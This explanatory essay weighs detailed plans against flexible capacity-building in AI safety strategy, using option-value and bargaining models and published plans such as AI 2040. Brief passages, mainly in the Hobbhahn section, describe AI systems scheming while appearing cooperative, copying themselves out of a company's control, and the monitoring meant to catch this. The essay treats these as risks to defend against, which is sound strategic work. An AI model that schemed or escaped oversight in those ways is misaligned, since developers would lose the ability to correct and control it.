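# Detailed Plans versus Adaptive Capacity in AI Safety Strategy

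## What the choice is: plans, theories of victory, playbooks and adaptive capacity

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, whether through misuse, loss of human control, or conflict between states competing to build it. People work on it in AI companies' safety teams, research non-profits, policy groups, philanthropic funders and government institutes. They all have to act on guesses about systems that nobody has built yet. They can commit to a particular route to a good outcome, or build up people, money, tools and relationships that would be useful on many routes. Almost nobody recommends doing only one of these, but people disagree about how to divide their effort and when to commit to a route.

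Suppose a funder has ten million dollars and two proposals. The first is a campaign for a treaty under which the United States, China and other states would cap the computing power used to train any AI model, with inspectors to catch violations. The second would train fifty generalist policy experts and place them in ministries, legislatures and think tanks. The treaty campaigners can say exactly what success would look like, but they need governments to want a limit, inspectors to be able to detect violations, and the cap to arrive before the systems it is supposed to prevent. If any of these conditions fails, most of the money is lost. The fifty experts could staff the treaty's inspectorate, draft a licensing law if no treaty comes, or handle an emergency that nobody has thought of. They could also drift into ordinary jobs and make no difference. In practice, the Machine Intelligence Research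 Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, calls for an international treaty, while Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* offers money for projects of the second kind.

The treaty campaign comes close to a detailed plan, which states a goal and an ordered set of steps, assumptions and responsible actors, and is specific enough that an outsider could tell if it failed. A roadmap is looser, just a dated or ordered list of intermediate goals that an organisation says it will pursue. The training programme builds adaptive capacity, meaning resources such as skilled people, money, tools, trust and access that their holders can use to meet needs they did not foresee. The funder's money also buys option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An organisation that hires good people and lets them respond to events may develop an emergent strategy over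 some years, meaning a consistent pattern of action that forms through experience without anyone intending it.

If the funder knew the odds, they could calculate which proposal to choose, but they face deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses this term for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three arguably apply to decisions about AI.

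The choice has become more pressing in late 2026 because there is more money to spend and possibly less time to spend it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone, according to its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The update attributes the haste partly to shorter timelines, which are estimates of when AI will have transformative effects, best stated as a probability distribution over years. One team there now works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the others hedge across arrival dates. In May 2026 the funder's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to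 deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. The staff had also begun to wait less for applications and to do more to decide what is missing and recruit founders to supply it. This is a move towards planning, but it takes far more staff time per dollar, so they closed one of their open calls to make room for it.

### Theories of victory

Much writing on AI risk describes only the outcomes to avoid. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argued in 2024 that the field should specify the outcome to aim for. It borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military strategy, where an article in War on the Rocks describes it as a causal story about how to defeat an adversary. For AI, a theory of victory describes a lasting safe end state and gives a plausible account of how to reach it.

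The end state, or endgame, must reduce existential risk from AI to a negligible level and hold it there for a very long time. Convergence Analysis suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The period must be this long because small annual risks accumulate. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for three centuries. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, which gives an expected time to failure of a thousand years, the chance of disaster in the first century is nearly 10 per cent. The endgame must also keep humanity's options open, since a secure tyranny would also keep existential risk low.

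The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every leading AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also tell people what to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory as a whole should be robust across different combinations of arrival date, speed of progress and difficulty of the technical problem.

Convergence Analysis examines three candidates without choosing among them. In a moratorium, states agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. They could lift it later, but it requires unprecedented global coordination and tight control over computing hardware. In the second candidate, the "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces the limit on everybody else. This makes enforcement much easier, provided that its builders can control it and make no serious mistake,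 because they might never get the chance to correct one. The third is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum blockchain platform. Governments and developers would favour technologies such as cybersecurity and biosecurity so that defence stays permanently ahead of attack. This approach bans no technology permanently, but companies follow profit, and it is often unclear beforehand whether an invention will help the defender or the attacker. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration would work better as a complement to another strategy, such as a moratorium, than alone.

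None of the three works in every scenario. A moratorium fails if rival states will not cooperate, and a Leviathan is harmful if nobody can control it. Convergence Analysis therefore concedes that a robust theory of victory is probably a set of conditionals: if one scenario holds, pursue endgame A by strategy X; if another holds, pursue endgame B by strategy Y. Somebody then has to notice which scenario has arrived and be able to change course. Where no theory is clearly preferable, Convergence Analysis leans towards interventions that serve several theories, and would commit fully to one theory or a few compatible ones only if such interventions were scarce. Its examples, raising public awareness and strengthening AI governance organisations, are forms of adaptive capacity. So although Convergence Analysis set out to define a goal, its position under uncertainty is close to that of the fifty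 policy experts.

However, usefulness across theories needs to be checked case by case. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine views of how the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all nine. A larger American lead over China looks valuable under some, but less valuable under those that try to preserve an international balance of power.

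### Karnofsky's playbook

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder that became Coefficient Giving, gave a different answer to people who kept asking what the plan was. Karnofsky thought the word "plan" suggests that failure is the default and that success means hitting several goals nobody would hit by accident. Starting a company fits that description, since doing nothing will certainly not produce one, but Karnofsky thought AI risk did not. Karnofsky instead proposed a playbook, a set of separately useful actions that people expand or drop according to what works, in no fixed order.

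The playbook had four entries. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Modest gains in the accuracy of training feedback might be enough for the first systems of roughly human ability, and a method that took few resources and kept working beyond that level would be a major success. Standards and monitoring could begin as a voluntary code full of loopholes. Even that would make careless releases more awkward, and a government might later copy the code into law. A successful but careful AI company could fund safety work and show others how to do it. Better information security could make stealing a powerful model take months, and that time might matter a great deal.

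The playbook rests on the premise that some success with an action helps a little, and a lot of success helps a lot, even if people badly neglect the other actions. This premise fits some of the four entries better than others. Karnofsky admitted that security alone would hardly put the world in a good position. He called the careful company the entry with the greatest potential for harm, because its leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. If standards are weak and alignment research is going badly, one more competitor at the frontier could make things worse. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic.) Trying several things is therefore not enough, because a playbook also needs a way to tell which plays can backfire.

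### Whether disaster is the default

The estimate behind the playbook comes from Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), which puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Developers might get safe systems of roughly human ability partly by luck, and those systems could then help with safety research, monitoring and computer security. Karnofsky expected the process to look dreadful from close up, with gameable standards and reckless people even in the best companies, but remarked that most successful human ventures look that way. One support for this view has since weakened. Karnofsky took some comfort from the fact that the leading models of 2023 learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers have since made reinforcement learning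 a much larger part of training, and Karnofsky had guessed that the situation would get worse in this respect.

*AGI Ruin*, which MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, argues that in worlds that survive, people wrote down a plan decades ago and did not keep it secret. The people in charge there look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. Yudkowsky saw gaping holes in every candidate plan. He regarded a plan as necessary but very far from sufficient, since he expected many worlds with plans to perish anyway.

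How much the two men disagree depends partly on what counts as success. Both camps cite nuclear weapons. After 1945, scientists and philosophers proposed theories of victory. Albert Einstein wanted a world government, and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its brief monopoly to force everyone else to disarm. Neither happened, and Convergence Analysis concludes that the world never reached security from nuclear war, since mutual deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally. Karnofsky counts the same eight decades among humanity's untidy successes, because no nuclear weapon has been detonated since 1945 except in tests. Someone who wants the risk to stay negligible for a thousand years will find muddling through inadequate even while it is working.

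The other part of the gap is how much a little extra effort achieves. Karnofsky models this with an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. If p is the chance of success, the gain from a small addition of effort is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 10 per cent and about 0.01 at 1 per cent. The same grant therefore achieves about twenty-five times as much at even odds as at 1 per cent. When the chance of success is that low, small improvements achieve almost nothing and only a large coordinated push will do.

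Jay Bailey's *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* (2026) draws the distinction in more everyday terms. Each brick improves a wall, but half a bridge is useless. Bailey counts MIRI's treaty demand as bridge thinking, because MIRI asks for what it believes necessary and considers anything less insufficient. A reply beneath the essay points out that the choice depends on the return to extra effort, which the level of risk does not settle. For example, if good tools for reading the inner workings of AI models would open up many easy gains while poor tools yield almost none, research into them is a bridge until good tools exist and a wall afterwards, whether the danger is 20 per cent or 90. If the odds of success follow a logistic curve as effort increases, low odds and low returns go together, which helps explain why pessimists ask for plans, but nobody has shown that the real curve has that shape.

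Pessimism doesn't always lead to a plan, either. Karnofsky writes that people who think humanity is doomed without a miracle commonly want to buy time and find unexpectedly brilliant people who may have unexpectedly great ideas. This is a highly concentrated bet on capacity. A bleak baseline is a reason to prefer a large bet over small improvements, but it doesn't settle whether that bet should be on a treaty or on talent.

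### From full plan to pure capacity

People's positions range between detailed plans and reliance on adaptive capacity. AI 2040: Plan A is near the detailed end, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a road map rather than a prediction. The strategy that *Have we already lost?* (2026) attributes to much of the field in 2024 was less complete. Its adherents would buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary commitments, then develop and control AI that could speed up research, and then use that AI to find technical and political solutions. They put the least effort into planning the last step, and many hoped to improvise it. One commenter objected that this had been the plan of a single community, centred on the research hub Constellation, while others were deliberately trying to keep different plans alive. The account was written two years later, so it is hard to tell how much of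 the strategy was planned and how much emerged along the way.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) argues that a long chain of steps is fragile. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be 43 per cent. The remedy is to add actions that work when the others' assumptions fail. With three independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 87.5 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the routes being independent, though, and if advanced AI arrives a few years early, it may close all three at once.

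Conditional plans spread the risk differently, by tying each course of action to circumstances. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts its plans by political will. Plan A is for strong international cooperation, which might allow ten years for a slow, controlled transition. Plan B is for when only the American government backs the effort, which might give a lead of one to three years. Plan C is for when only a leading company does, and the lead might be two to nine months. Plan D is for when institutional support is minimal and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

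An if-then commitment goes further, because it is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. It needs a trigger, an observable event or measurement chosen beforehand as the signal to change course. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. If a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer must make sure that determined users cannot extract that help and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model. A developer that cannot do this must not deploy the model or even store it. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can make the same promise, since the sceptics expect to do little more than testing. A company that expects to reach the trigger in a given year can also build a roadmap by working back to when the safeguards must be ready. The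 weak point is measurement, because most tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but a pass is harder to interpret.

A robust strategy requires less foresight because it does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is the best in none. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* attempts such a strategy for Europe, with twenty policy options that its researchers judged to perform well in all five of their scenarios. Karnofsky's playbook is similar, though he selected its entries by judgement rather than by testing them against a set of scenarios.

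*Path to Victory* (2026), an essay on how the AI safety community should organise itself, is an example from the far end. It argues that no central authority is going to make a plan and assign tasks, so most people should pick one thing they can do well and produce building blocks that others can use. One reader replied that a person could follow all of this advice and still have no idea what to do about AI risk. The author was content to call it a "meta-plan" and granted that the value of a block depends on the chance that someone will build on it. The same objection applies to the fifty policy experts, since their option value is real only if somebody eventually exercises the option.

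An organisation need not take the same position as the field as a whole. *Components of strategic clarity*, part of a draft report on long-term AI governance, distinguishes clarity, consensus and coherence, which people often confuse. Clarity is having a sound account of how one's actions lead to a good outcome, consensus is everyone sharing the same account, and coherence only requires that different groups do not wreck one another's work. A field could pursue clear but conflicting plans without consensus, provided that it kept a minimum of coherence. The funder could therefore support both the treaty campaign and the fifty experts, since a treaty would need inspectors and negotiators. It would be much harder to combine a treaty campaign with a campaign to widen America's lead over China.

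## What decision theory says about committing early or keeping options open

Economists have long studied when to commit to a project and when to wait, mostly with factories and undeveloped land in mind. Their models show which facts matter when the funder chooses between the treaty campaign and the fifty experts, though they can't settle which to back. A simplified version of that choice, with invented numbers, illustrates this.

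Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, to which the funder assigns probability p, the great powers are willing to sign a treaty limiting computing power. In the second, they are not, and the useful work is drafting domestic licensing laws. The treaty campaign yields 10 units of benefit in the first world and 0 in the second. The experts yield 6 in either world, provided they know which one they are in before they start. They yield less than 10 because they start later and know less about inspecting data centres than people who have worked only on that.

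The funder finds the expected value of each option by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. The campaign is worth 10p, which is 5 at even odds, while the experts are worth 6. The campaign is the better choice when p is above 0.6. That threshold is the ratio of 6 to 10, so a funder who valued a treaty at 12 would switch at 0.5.

Dividing the money does not help in this simple case. Giving each project half yields 2.5 plus 3, or 5.5, which is worse than spending everything on the experts. Dividing it makes sense only if the returns on each project diminish as it grows, or if a small first step provides information.

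### The value of waiting

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) uses the example of a factory to explain the value of information. A firm can build the factory for $800, and it will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today. Building now therefore has an expected net gain of $300, and the firm should do so under the usual textbook rule.

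But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would give up the first year's sale but avoid paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. This policy is worth $386 today. The freedom to decide later is therefore worth $86, which the firm loses by building at once.

If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should instead build immediately, because the income it would lose by waiting outweighs the protection against a bad price. It should also build immediately if the choice is now or never, such as when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Waiting has option value only if the firm cannot get its money back once it builds and can still invest later.

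Waiting can be very valuable. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) models a project whose benefits and cost both change unpredictably over time. In simulations with reasonable inputs, investors did best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. That is a demanding standard for a treaty campaign, because a political opening may close long before the case for using it is that strong.

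Environmental economists had reached the same idea earlier. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers projects whose environmental costs are uncertain and permanent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates that model as a choice about a piece of land. A planner can develop the land now or wait until a second period, when the true benefits become known, but can never undo the development. If the planner replaces the unknown benefits with today's average estimate, preservation looks less valuable than it is, because the average ignores the chance to make a better choice after learning the true benefits.

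Fisher writes the missing value as E[max] − max E. The first term is the average result when the planner learns the facts and then picks the best use of the land. The second is the average result when the planner must choose beforehand and picks the use with the best average. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the planner being risk-averse. Fisher also shows that the theory of investment in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book leads to the same expression.

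Under the formula, the experts are worth 6 if they learn which world they are in before choosing their work. If they have to choose first and the odds are even, they guess right half the time and are worth 3 on average. The option value is the difference, 3, and all of it comes from learning, so delaying the choice without learning anything would gain nothing. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as a requirement for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

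### When the signal may not come in time

The example so far assumes that the experts always find out in time. If they do so only with probability q, and otherwise have to guess, their value at even odds is 6q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 3q. The campaign is still worth 5, so the experts are the better choice only if q is greater than two thirds. If the funder thinks a treaty is slightly more likely than not, with p at 0.55, q has to exceed about 0.81. At p = 0.6, the two projects are worth the same even if the experts are certain to find out in time.

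A q of two thirds is harder to reach than it looks, because three things all have to happen. Evidence has to appear early enough, somebody has to recognise it, and the experts have to be free to change what they are doing. If each has an independent 85 per cent chance, q is about 0.61, which is below two thirds, so the campaign is the better choice.

A misleading signal causes a similar problem. If the experts always get a signal and always follow it, but it is sometimes wrong, it must be right more than five times in six for them to beat the campaign at even odds. *Real Real Options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2014) points out a similar weakness in standard options theory, which assumes that managers have precise information about a project and act on it. It argues that the theory therefore greatly overestimates the value firms can get from flexibility, and that managers who ignore the formulas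 may have good reason to. The paper's evidence about how managers behave is largely anecdotal, but the objection is stronger for AI than for most investments, because tests of what AI systems can do are harder to interpret than sales figures.

The value of an option also depends on who will hold it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes the argument that we should prevent extinction so that later generations can decide carefully what to do, because careful and well-meaning people may not be the ones in control. The funder has a smaller version of this problem, since fifty experts in ministries work for ministers, who may have already decided what to do.

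A funder with a doubtful signal can pay for a better one. Posen and colleagues describe a firm that first sells a new product in a test market and launches it nationally only if demand is good. The funder might spend 1 unit on exploratory talks with officials to learn which world it is in. If it then runs the campaign in the first world and trains the experts in the second, it expects 5 plus 3, less 1 for the talks, or 7 in all. This is the simplest case in which a hybrid beats both pure strategies, but it works only if the talks settle the question and the campaign loses little by starting late.

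### What people can undo

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, so the campaign and the experts are not simply the irreversible choice and the flexible one. Suppose campaigners persuade politicians to worry about some risk and later decide this was a mistake. Once they stop, other business may push the issue off the agenda, and the politicians might have noticed it a few years later anyway, so some of the effect fades without anybody trying to reverse it.

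Delay has permanent effects too. If a field starts recruiting two years late, it loses two years of its recruits' work and has fewer policy windows left before action comes too late. MichaelA concludes that waiting can be better than acting only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Even then, they have to weigh the improvement against what they lose by waiting. Harm can also accumulate during the delay. A regulator who puts off pollution controls to save money may find that the lake is beyond repair, and in such cases acting early keeps options open.

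Building capacity can also close options. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) suggest that the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good, may find it hard to undo making its brand explicitly political or growing large. A funder that trains hundreds of people cannot easily return to a small field of close colleagues.

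### Exploration and exploitation

The probability of learning in time also depends on whether the organisation looks for the signal. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why organisations tend to stop looking. Exploration covers search, experimentation and discovery, while exploitation covers refinement, efficiency and execution, and the two compete for the same money and attention. An organisation that only explores gets little use from its experiments and ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular skill, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate approach.

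These terms do not correspond exactly to capacity and plans. An expert who writes the same kind of briefing for ten years is exploiting, while a treaty campaign that tries out several ways of inspecting data centres is exploring. March also explains how an organisation can drift away from exploration without anyone deciding to give it up. Refining a familiar method usually brings quick and reliable rewards, whereas the rewards of exploration come late or never. Each success makes the organisation better at what it already does, which makes alternatives look worse by comparison.

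March tested part of this argument by simulating a 50-person organisation with official beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. Nobody observes the facts directly. In each period, people adopt some of the official beliefs, and the organisation learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Averaged over 80 runs, the official beliefs ended up most accurate when the organisation learned quickly from its members and they adopted its beliefs slowly, because slow learners kept disagreeing long enough for the organisation to learn from them.

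The result was stronger when March let the world change, giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. The official beliefs became more accurate at first, but once everyone agreed, nobody was left to correct them, and their accuracy fell to chance. Giving each member a 10 per cent chance of being replaced in each period prevented this. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew overlapped less with the official beliefs. Much of the benefit would disappear if the organisation chose recruits who already agreed with it.

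This simple simulation shows how the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in real organisations. It suggests that the funder should care about more than the number of experts, because fifty people who took the same course and were chosen for holding the approved opinions could all miss the same evidence.

### Why binding oneself can help

The argument so far treats p as a fact that the funder can discover but not change. In bargaining, a commitment can change what the other side does. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and could hold out for almost that much. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would rather walk away. If the seller understands the bet, he should accept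 $16,000, so the buyer does better by having fewer acceptable choices.

The tactic works only under strict conditions. Schelling calls such a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. The bet fails if the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. If buyer and seller each commit by letter before hearing from the other, they may be stuck with incompatible demands and no sale. People can also pledge their reputation, as when a union tells its members that anything under $2 would be a defeat, but this works only if both the demand and the outcome are public.

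In the worked example, suppose that publicly committing to a treaty persuades hesitant governments that the effort is serious, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The campaign is then worth 6.5 and beats the experts even if they always learn in time. If the announcement instead hardens opposition and p falls to 0.4, the campaign is worth only 4. Schelling's essay is about bargains in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a charitable funder cannot bind a government. The tactic is easier for states, whose legislatures can forbid negotiators to accept a treaty without inspections, and for AI companies that make if-then commitments in public.

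Commitment can raise the payoff as well as the odds. Pankaj Ghemawat's 1991 book *Commitment* attributes companies' lasting success to choices that they cannot easily undo. According to IESE Business School's summary, irreversible decisions build capabilities specific to the firm, and those give it a competitive advantage. This may explain the campaign's extra 4 units. Trained inspectors, agreed technical standards and a negotiating team that officials trust would be worth much less for any other purpose, and generalists could not produce them at short notice. This specialisation would then make the campaign both risky and valuable. Peteraf's 1992 *A Review of Ghemawat's Commitment* notes that Ghemawat tried to make commitment the sole explanation of lasting differences in firms' performance. The case for a treaty campaign does not need so strong a claim. Ghemawat also recommended pacing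 commitments until more information is available.

Flexibility can be a handicap if other people notice it. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Flexibility Becomes a Liability*, diversified firms can stumble in new markets because they can move their resources elsewhere. A rival has more reason to make things difficult for a newcomer it expects to leave under pressure. Similarly, a government might hesitate to risk its political standing on a treaty whose main backers could switch to another cause next year.

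### Coordination

A public plan can also help people who want the same thing. Suppose two funders each choose between backing a treaty and backing domestic licensing, and either option would work if both supported it. The result is worth 10 if they back the same option and 2 if they split, because then neither campaign has enough support. If each chooses independently, as if by tossing a coin, they match half the time and the expected value is 6. If someone publishes a common plan and both follow it, the value is 10.

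Both options work equally well in this example, so the gain of 4 requires no foresight. Even a plan chosen at random would produce it, as long as both funders know about the plan and expect each other to follow it. If each funder published its own plan on the same day, they could end up like Schelling's buyer and seller, whose letters crossed. The gain also depends on how bad a mismatch is. If groups with different plans avoid damaging one another's work, so that a mismatch is worth 8, they can expect 9 without a common plan, and publishing one adds only 1.

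Agreeing on one plan is a mistake when one group is enough to carry out a plan and nobody knows which plan will work. In the two-world example, suppose a treaty campaign is worth 10 in the first world, a licensing campaign is worth 10 in the second, and each is worth nothing in the other world. If the two worlds are equally likely and both funders back the treaty, the expected value is 5. If each funder backs a different campaign, one campaign is sure to succeed and they get 10.

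On competition, March argues that independent projects usually do worse on average than a single coordinated effort, but vary more. The extra variation can help when only the best result counts, but it does harm when the aim is to avoid the worst. AI safety has tasks of both kinds. If one group finds a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, others can copy it, which favours several independent attempts. If one company's careless release could be disastrous, a common standard is worth more than a variety of experiments, assuming the standard is good.

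### What the models leave out

The firm deciding whether to build a widget factory knows both possible prices and their probabilities, but the funder has no record of past AI treaties from which to estimate p. Two reasonable people could put p at 0.5 and 0.65 and reach opposite conclusions. An advocate can also adjust the payoffs until the preferred project wins. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for showing what someone must believe to prefer a project. For example, a person who backs the experts at even odds, and accepts the payoffs of 10 and 6, must believe the experts have more than a two-thirds chance of learning in time, which other people can dispute. Minimax regret and robust decision making avoid relying on a single value of p by comparing options across many possible futures.

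The simplest models also leave out opponents. The price of widgets does not depend on what the firm intends to do, but AI companies can lobby against a treaty once they hear of it, or move their data centres to a country that will not sign. They can also lower q by withholding the information that would show which world the experts are in. Schelling does study people who react to one another, but his house example assumes the seller knows exactly what the buyer wants. A government negotiating over AI may not know how much its rival values a lead, or whether the rival's public refusal to compromise is real.

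Capacity also loses value while it goes unused. If the experts lose 10 per cent of their value each year because people leave, skills become outdated and friendly officials move on, their 6 units fall to 5.4 after one year and about 4.9 after two. At even odds, the campaign would then be the better choice even if the experts were certain to learn the truth at the end of the second year. Plans lose value too, since negotiators who draft a treaty around one generation of chips may have to rewrite it for the next. The funder needs to know whether capacity or plans lose value faster, and how long it will have to wait for a signal.

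## What writing one plan out in full reveals

The option models take each project as given and don't test whether the treaty campaign's steps fit together. Writing the steps down in order may show that they don't. Partly for this reason, several people in AI safety have written plans out at length since the start of 2025.

### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, published a post called *What's the short timeline plan?* He thought it plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and argued that models had become so capable that it was irresponsible to act without a clear plan. He thought even people who expected slower progress should give this timeline more than a 10 per cent chance, which was enough to need a plan. He wrote for an imaginary company that believed the 2027 date and would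 do whatever he proposed, as long as it caused no more than three months' delay.

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The first is that by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Otherwise nobody could be sure that whoever ran the model was using the other safeguards. The second is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A company that met both goals could use the AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and use the results to make the next system safe.

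The measures come in two layers. The first, which Hobbhahn considered indispensable, includes keeping the models' written reasoning readable, monitoring and containing them, learning how scheming arises, testing, and security. The second includes better training methods, more openness about companies' safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first. He put basic research there too, because relying on a breakthrough within two or three years seemed too risky. He compared the plan to asking for brakes on a car before anyone has considered airbags or seat belts.

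He called the post low-effort and listed its faults. A company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning. He would accept double the running cost for it in ordinary use, and up to five times the cost where the stakes were high. He had combined many safeguards without evidence that they would fail in different circumstances. Some of the security measures would take years to develop, so a company would have to start on them while they still seemed unnecessary. He also thought no company could build the safety culture he wanted in time, so planners should assume it would be missing.

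Hobbhahn assumed that governments would not react in time, which left everything to the companies and to technical tools. A commenter on the post found this reasonable but wanted a second plan built on the opposite assumption, with briefings for senior policymakers, emergency preparations, and proposals ready for a government that suddenly became worried, as the American government did about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The commenter could respond to the assumption because Hobbhahn had written down that he expected no major treaties or legislation. A general call to prepare for short timelines would have left it unstated.

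### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a method for finding such faults deliberately. It had already published AI 2027, a forecast in story form that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal try to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better.

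At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If two countries sign an agreement, the writer has to consider how each would try to escape it. Readers can then change an assumption and see whether the story still holds. They might suppose that alignment is harder than the writer thought, or that a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

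Some proposals turn out to have little content. A person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may have little in mind beyond a feeling that democracy is good. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but it won't help much if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for. A plan to beat China to advanced AI usually leaves out what the winner would do with a year's lead.

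A policy can also miss the main problem. Suppose an American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, isn't sure it can trust that AI, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. A law that makes developers liable for harm does little to resolve this situation. The law's defenders may reply that they had terrorists in mind, or that liability is one useful part of a larger package, and the AI Futures Project accepts both answers. It suggests they look for a scenario in which their policy does make a difference, then consider how much they had to change their picture of the future to find one.

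The most useful example comes from the group's drafting. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. While writing the scene, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build the technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

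Kokotajlo later qualified this finding in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said inspectors could visit the data centres today and confirm that the chips were switched off. That would be very expensive, because idle chips serve no customers and new monitored data centres would take six to eighteen months to get working. The devices therefore make a deal much cheaper, though a deal could begin without them. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would then add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The funder in the running example can therefore pay for engineering work before any negotiation starts, though few people would expect a treaty campaign to need it.

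One reader objected that the equilibrium test assumes governments are rational, while President Trump's tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim. The AI Futures Project had allowed for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, if the writer explains why. But nobody can explain a whim in advance, so the method will tend to miss such events.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The group then applied the test to its own recommendations. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, appeared in July 2026 with Eisenhower's remark about plans and planning on its front page. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it the least bad plan they knew of. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by a decade. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

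AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the following year the United States and China make a deal. It has four principles, which Kokotajlo set out for 80,000 Hours:

- The parties forbid the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI does AI research, often called an intelligence explosion.
- AI developers publish their research, including how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
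- Companies in many countries can therefore catch up, and no single project gains an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power that they have built since signing it.

To make that destruction possible without a war, America builds its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can reach the other's. Each side's chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending a signal to continue. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

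The parties halt AI development for about six months in 2029 while they install the monitoring equipment. They then raise a shared limit on capability until the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts and the parties stop again. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy.

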